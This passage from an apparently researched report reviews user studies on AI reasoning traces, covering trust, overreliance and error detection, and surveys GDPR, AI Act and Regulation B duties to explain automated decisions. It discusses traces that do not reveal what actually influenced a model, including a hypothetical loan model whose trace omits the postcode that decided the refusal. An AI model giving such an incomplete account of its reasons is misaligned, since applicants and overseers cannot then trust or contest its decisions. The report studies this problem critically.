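| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time in minutes | 43 | 59 | 51 |

Summaries made people trust the assistant slightly more but didn't improve their scores. This is the cleanest result in the experiment, because the answer-only and summary groups used the same model, GPT-5. The summary group also took 16 minutes longer, though part of that time went to extra questions about the reasoning.

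People who saw full traces did worse than both other groups. They scored 0.46 points more than they would have by copying, compared with 1.18 points more for people who saw only answers. This may be because full traces led more people to copy. When asked how they had used the assistant, 35% of the full-trace group described it mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. But total scores can't be used to tell whether people accepted more wrong answers, which would be overreliance, or rejected more right ones.

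Something other than the traces may have caused the lower scores. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a small downloadable model. It did as well as GPT-5 on the ten questions, but it may have explained its answers less clearly or answered follow-up questions less helpfully. The button was another difference between the groups. A fourth group using gpt-oss-20b with its trace hidden would have shown how much the trace mattered.

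All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate. Full traces didn't raise people's estimates, but the people who read them didn't notice that they had done worse than the others.

Participants' confidence in individual answers was no more realistic, averaging between 81 and 83 out of 100 when they were right between 55% and 62% of the time. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.289 for answers alone, 0.296 for summaries and 0.342 for full traces. Giving every answer a confidence of 50 would have produced a better score of 0.25.

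In a workshop version of *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) suggested three ways a full trace could mislead people. It could take up attention they need for checking, its fluency could feel like understanding, or its argument could fix a conclusion in their minds before they had thought for themselves. The full study gives little support to the first, since its three groups rated their workload about the same, although people can avoid the extra work by not reading the trace. About a tenth of the full-trace group called the traces a burden, and one participant asked the assistant to "dumb it down".

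The idea about conclusions might explain why the button didn't help. Fernandes and colleagues meant the button to make people think before they saw the answer. But a trace usually reveals which option the model favours, so the button may have hidden very little.

Some evidence supports the idea about fluency. People found the assistant more interesting and exciting when it showed its reasoning, and those who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues think people took the pleasant experience as a sign that they were doing well. But people may instead have enjoyed the task because they thought they were doing well. The researchers asked about both only at the end and didn't vary enjoyment independently, so we can't tell from the data which came first.

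### Finding planted mistakes

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested error detection more directly. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to school arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, written in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one mistake in some of the solutions. Participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

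| Format | Located the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Chose it as overall favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One solution, with how many others agreed | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

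Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer aren't the ones that help them most. This seems right for plans. Participants liked plans about as much as plain steps (13 votes to 11) but located far fewer of the mistakes in the plans.

The false alarms are weaker evidence. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. Three extra false alarms could easily be chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against smaller problems and templates, because only those two formats had mistakes planted in factual questions.

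Plain steps did best on almost every measure in this study, so it doesn't show that traces fail to help people evaluate answers. People also rated plain steps the easiest to understand and said they would rely on them most. They gave these ratings on a separate problem, so the ratings don't show whether anyone trusted a solution with a mistake in it. The study lacks a good comparison with showing no steps at all. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method of planting mistakes doesn't suit direct answers well, since there is little working in which to locate one.

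The solutions were also very short, averaging fewer than four steps, which made them much closer to a textbook's worked solution than to a raw trace with thousands of words of false starts. A reader can check four steps of arithmetic one by one. The plain steps may have worked well because they justified the answer well, which fits the view that people benefit from whatever lets them verify an answer.

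Earlier research on explanations raised similar doubts. According to Lim and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed that richer explanations don't necessarily help people oversee an AI system, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people check an answer only when checking takes little enough effort. If so, a long trace is unlikely to prevent overreliance when reading it takes longer than solving the problem.

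### Making a trace easier to read

Readers find raw traces hard work. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed four groups of 25 people the same five questions about dates and events, with answers. One group also saw raw traces from DeepSeek's R1, and two others saw summaries or after-the-fact explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those traces. The last group saw short, correct derivations that a rule-based program generated.

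| What people saw | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Mentally demanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Derivation by fixed rules | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Higher numbers mean more agreement, except in the last column, where they mean more mental effort. The raw traces, which had generally been the best for training models, did worst on every measure.

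People thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the raw traces, even though GPT-4o-mini had instructions to keep each summary under 100 words and so would normally have left out much of the trace. How complete an account feels to a reader is evidently a poor guide to what it leaves out.

These were only ratings, and Bhambri and colleagues didn't test whether people who saw summaries judged the answers better. They also found a large difference in mental effort, whereas Fernandes and colleagues found almost none. The tasks may explain the different results, since Bhambri's participants had to rate the trace and so had a reason to read it closely, while Fernandes's participants were answering logic questions and could skip it.

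Another way to help readers is to organise the trace without removing anything. In *RETRACE* (2025), Felder, Miller and colleagues describe a tool that uses a second AI model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. The reader sees a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. The reader can view the phases as blocks or as a timeline.

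Felder and colleagues tested both views against the raw text with 18 people, mostly from technical subjects, whom they recruited through a university mailing list. Each person used all three formats, on different problems, to read R1's solutions to a school arithmetic question, a logic puzzle and a question about a medieval war. The results were mostly favourable:

- People described the model's strategy better with the tool, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 for both views, compared with 1 for the raw text.
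- When they estimated how much of the trace R1 had spent on checking, their median error was 0.3 percentage points with either view and 14.6 with the raw text. The tool displayed the share, so they only had to read it off.
- They found the raw text the hardest to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the new views.
- The views differed on one task, finding the point at which the model became confident. With the blocks, 13 people found it, compared with 11 using the raw text and only 8 using the timeline.

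Neither the blocks nor the timeline made people better at judging whether R1's answer was correct. With the raw text, 17 of 18 judged it correctly, compared with 17 using the blocks and 16 using the timeline. The questions were easy enough that almost nobody needed help, so the experiment couldn't have detected much improvement.

The tool did show people something about how R1 worked. On the question about the war, 88% of the steps in the trace were checking or refinement. One participant noticed that the model had solved the problem by the end of the second phase in all three tasks. That could interest a customer who pays for the trace, but it doesn't help her decide whether the answer is right.

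People can also prefer and trust a structured trace even when researchers haven't measured any benefit from it. In *Think²* (2026), evaluators preferred traces that followed a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation, and considered them more trustworthy. Given Lim's results with plans, that preference is weak evidence that such traces would help anyone find a mistake.

### Guessing which steps mattered

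A reader who understands every sentence of a trace may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, with 80 graduates and traces from R1 and Qwen-3, another downloadable model. They deleted one sentence from a trace, kept the rest and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one. Participants then saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the one whose removal would change the later one.

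People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. Accuracy was 38% on R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer for half the questions, but the most popular choice on those questions was right only 40% of the time.

One of Levy's examples shows why the test is so hard. The problem is to find how far James runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence it depends on is a remark that the model will break the problem down step by step. When that remark is removed, the model begins its next sentence with a question about what to find first. A reader might instead have chosen an earlier sentence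 that gives the length of a sprint.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't take traces at face value. That is fair advice for an engineer looking for the cause of an error, but it matters much less to someone checking that 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Deleting a sentence can also change the next one without affecting the final answer, and the test may still count that as a dependency.

Readers' carelessness is probably not to blame. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compares the links between steps visible in the text with a measure of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. The measure did not predict the visible links significantly better than picking the nearest steps did. If the text doesn't show which steps influenced the model, reading it more carefully won't reveal them.

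### Which formats helped with what

Putting the results side by side shows how little the evidence for one benefit supports another:

| Comparison | Trust and preference | Accuracy | Error detection | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary instead of answer alone (Fernandes and colleagues) | More trust | No clear difference | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Full trace instead of answer alone (Fernandes and colleagues) | More trust | Worse, but with a different model | Not tested separately | Not tested |
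| Plain steps instead of a plan and solution (Lim and colleagues) | Slightly higher reliance, similar preference | Not tested | Better at locating mistakes | Not tested |
| Summary instead of raw trace (Bhambri and colleagues) | Easier to follow | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Interactive view instead of raw trace (Felder and colleagues) | Strongly preferred | Not tested | No clear difference in judging answers | Not tested |

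Readers generally trust or like an AI system's output more when it comes with readable reasoning. In these experiments, they were better at detecting errors only when the working was short enough to check step by step. Felder's participants understood the trace better, but understanding it is different from learning to solve the problem. To test learning, researchers would have to give participants new problems without the AI system, as in the studies of incorrect worked examples.

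### Readers who know something the system doesn't

Most participants were paid volunteers recruited online or people at universities, and none of the main experiments asked professionals to judge work from their own field. A programmer reviewing a change to software she maintains can run the program and may know which parts tend to break. She might learn much more from a note on what the system tried than a stranger would from a trace about sprints.

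The sessions were also short, usually an hour or less, so people had little time to learn when a particular system tends to go wrong. Learning this is one of the better reasons to read a system's traces regularly.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate models could change the results. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time. Copying the assistant more often lowers her score if it is right half the time, but raises her score if it is right 90% of the time, even if she copies only because a long trace impressed her. She would still accept the one answer in ten that is wrong. Researchers who reported only her overall accuracy would credit the trace with a benefit, even though it had made her worse at catching mistakes.

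The questions were also self-contained. The reader of a logic puzzle has the same information as the model, so a trace can't show her that the model has misunderstood her circumstances. These experiments therefore didn't test that benefit, which was the best reason to show the trace to the traveller going to Leeds, who needed a return ticket.

The studies also didn't test a selective report. The summaries came closest, but they weren't designed to include the abandoned approaches a reader would most want to know about.

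An experiment could test both with travel plans. Each participant would get a description of a trip and two recommendations, one of which rested on a wrong assumption about what she needed. Everyone would see the fares that supported each recommendation. One group would see only these, while each of the other groups would also get a selective report, an ordinary summary or the full trace. The researchers would count how many people in each group rejected the bad recommendation and how many wrongly rejected the good one.

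Suppose 60% of people catch the bad recommendation from the fares alone, and a selective report raises this to 75%. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would need about 600 people in total, only slightly more than Fernandes and colleagues recruited. Asking the same people to plan another trip without help a week later would also test learning.

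## What the law requires people to be told

Someone whose bank refuses her a loan can't ignore the decision the way a traveller can ignore bad advice from an AI system, and the law gives her some right to know the reasons. The main rules are in EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and US credit law. They protect people affected by important decisions, so they don't cover someone who asks a system to factor 8051 or find a coach to Leeds. They differ in how much of the process a decision-maker must explain and in how strictly they require the stated reasons to be the actual ones.

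### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm said the logic was a trade secret. It had sent her a score that showed very good credit, and had told her only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the law. The firm still told her nothing more, and the dispute over enforcing the ruling went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

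The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The firm therefore had to explain how its real assessment differed so much from the score it had sent the applicant, CK. A plausible justification for refusing people like her would not have been enough. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand what led to it.

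The Court was less demanding about the amount of detail. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court held that a firm can't meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let the person understand which of her data the system used. The Court suggested it could be enough to give her a contrastive explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, such as "We would have approved the contract if you had no unpaid bills."

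A firm also can't decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. If it thinks the information would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. CK might never see the formula, but someone independent of the firm could check the explanation against it.

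### Decisions that people make with an AI system

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. It applies to systems on a list in the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Something that played no part in a decision can hardly be one of its main elements, although Article 86 doesn't contain the word "actually".

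The right to an explanation under Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer considers a model's recommendation and then refuses a loan, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but have one under Article 86. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should matter most when people make decisions with a model's help.

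It is less clear when people can start using it. The EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight among the reasons for the amendments. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will now apply to the listed systems only from 2 December 2027.

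The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to apply already. The article is in Chapter IX, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the remaining provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk before then, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading seems more natural, but a court may have to decide.

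### American credit refusals

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. If a scoring system counted the age of her car heavily against her, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see how the car's age relates to repaying a loan.

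The notice can be very short, though. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice may say "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address long enough.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes ways to identify the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 20 points for existing debts, 15 for time in their job and 25 for payment history, while the applicant gets 8, 12 and 24. She is 12 points short on debts, 3 on time in her job and 1 on payment history, so her debts are the main reason.

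The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the duty to give reasons isn't among the three areas of change that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists. The amendments took effect on 21 July despite a lawsuit, according to National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. In one of them, the CFPB now holds that the law behind Regulation B doesn't make lenders liable just because a practice affects one group more than others. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may therefore find it harder to challenge the refusal on that ground.

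The CFPB also used to have guidance on lending decisions made by complex algorithms. Its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on a sample form if that isn't the factor it actually used, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) repeated that reasons must be specific. In May 2025, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and the 2023 one (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025).

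The withdrawal of the guidance probably changed little about what lenders must disclose. The CFPB didn't question the guidance's content in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and the official commentary still requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered. The law firm Krieg DeVault warns that lenders can't excuse noncompliance by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

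### One refused loan under all three rules

Suppose a bank has a reasoning model assess loan applications, and the model turns down a woman who asked for 10,000. Its trace is 3,000 words long and includes these points:

- Her debt payments take up 45% of her income, which the model considers too much.
- She has been in her job for only five months, which the model also counts against her.
- A large payment into her account might be gambling winnings. The model then sees that she had sold a car, and drops the idea.
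- Another customer with a similar income failed to repay his loan. The model gives his name.

The trace doesn't mention her postcode. The bank then reruns the application several times, changing one detail each time. The model approves the loan if her debt payments are 35% of her income or if she lives in a different district, but it still refuses if she has been in her job for two years. The refusal therefore depended on both her debts and her postcode.

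| Rule | What she would receive |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR, if the model decided alone | An explanation of how the model used her data, including her postcode. The bank could add that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been 35% of her income, or if she had lived in another district. |
| Article 86, if a loan officer made the final decision | An explanation that the model recommended refusal and how far the officer relied on this, with her debts and her postcode among the main elements of the decision |
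| Regulation B | A notice that gives "debt payments compared with income" and "place of residence" as the reasons |

The bank wouldn't have to quote the trace in these explanations. It could leave out the gambling theory, since the model had dropped it. But it couldn't safely copy its reasons from the trace, because the applicant would then read about her debts and her job but not about the postcode, which mattered more than the job.

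Some developers withhold the trace, so the bank may never have had it. That is unlikely to excuse the bank, because the CJEU held that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain, and the bank can rerun an application without the trace.

### True reasons that don't help

An applicant can receive a true reason for a refusal, act on it and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example from American public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. The language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

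Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. For refusals with several possible reasons, 17,859 explanations fully covered at least one true reason. In 37% of these explanations, no change to the facts cited would have reversed the refusal. The most capable models cited facts that could have reversed the refusal, if changed, in 92% to 99% of these refusals.

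These rules were exact, so Arunkumar could calculate which changes would reverse a refusal. A bank whose model weighs an application has no such rules and would have to try combinations of changes. The example still shows an advantage of the CJEU's suggestion, because the housing authority has to mention both the assets and the home to tell the family truthfully what would have led to a different result. For credit scoring, Regulation B similarly forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but the applicant may still not know how large a change she needs to make.

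### Whether a trace is an explanation or a record

The CJEU's judgment, Article 86 and Regulation B don't mention reasoning traces. A trace is a poor explanation under all three. A description of every step is too long to satisfy the CJEU's judgment, and a trace may leave out a factor that mattered. But a trace can also be a record, and people may have other rights to see records.

The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. In CK's case, the CJEU said that her right of access covered the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet had generated about her. A passage in a trace speculating that a loan applicant gambles is also information about that applicant. By the same reasoning, the applicant could ask for a copy if the bank has kept it, and perhaps have a mistake corrected. The bank would have to protect the customer named in the trace. The case concerned a score, so it doesn't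 settle whether this argument works for traces.

American lenders must generally keep for 25 months any written information they used to evaluate a consumer's application. This arguably includes a trace that led to a refusal. If so, the lender would have to preserve the trace, making it available for an investigation, but the rule wouldn't entitle the applicant to a copy.

### Rules written for scoring models

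A short and faithful account is useful to the applicant because an invented reason could lead them to fix the wrong thing, and 3,000 words of working could make the real reason hard to find. The law therefore doesn't allow the kind of explanation that RIETO gave for its lathe plans, where the reasons only had to support the result. A bank can't justify a refusal by citing a sound lending principle that its system never applied.

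The objection to these rules is that they suit systems that add up points. With a scorecard, the bank can calculate how many points the applicant lost on each factor, and she has little use for the rest of the arithmetic. A reasoning model has no table of points. Regulation B's commentary has separate instructions for scoring systems and for "judgmental" ones, where the reasons must come from what the decision-maker actually reviewed. A model that reads an application and writes out its reasoning works more like a loan officer than a scorecard, but it isn't a person, so neither set of instructions fits it well.

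A trace can also contain a mistake that a list of factors would hide. Suppose a loan applicant is a teacher whose school renews her September-to-June contract every year. The model writes that she will be out of work in July and refuses the loan. "Employment status" is then a true and specific reason, but she would need to see the sentence about July to learn that the model misunderstood her contract. The CJEU rejected descriptions of every step because people can't easily understand them, but that is a poor reason to withhold a sentence in plain English.

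A defender of short accounts can answer that the bank should have explained how it interpreted the teacher's contract, since this was part of the procedure it actually applied. The GDPR does seem to require that explanation, though Regulation B doesn't. But someone first has to notice the assumption, as with the single ticket to Leeds, and the teacher is more likely to notice it than the bank.

*CoreThink* (2025), a technical paper on AI reasoning, summarises a 2023 legal analysis by Wasserman-Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, which concluded that explanations written after a decision often fail to serve the law's purposes, including fair procedure and better decisions. *CoreThink* applies the same criticism to traces and warns that relying on them can mislead people in legal disputes. This makes it risky to replace the short account with the trace, but it doesn't rule out giving the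 applicant both.

A bank could send an applicant the reasons it has tested and let her ask for the passages of the trace that concern her. The teacher would find the mistake about July. The applicant with the debts would learn from the tested reasons that her postcode counted against her, which she couldn't have found in the trace.
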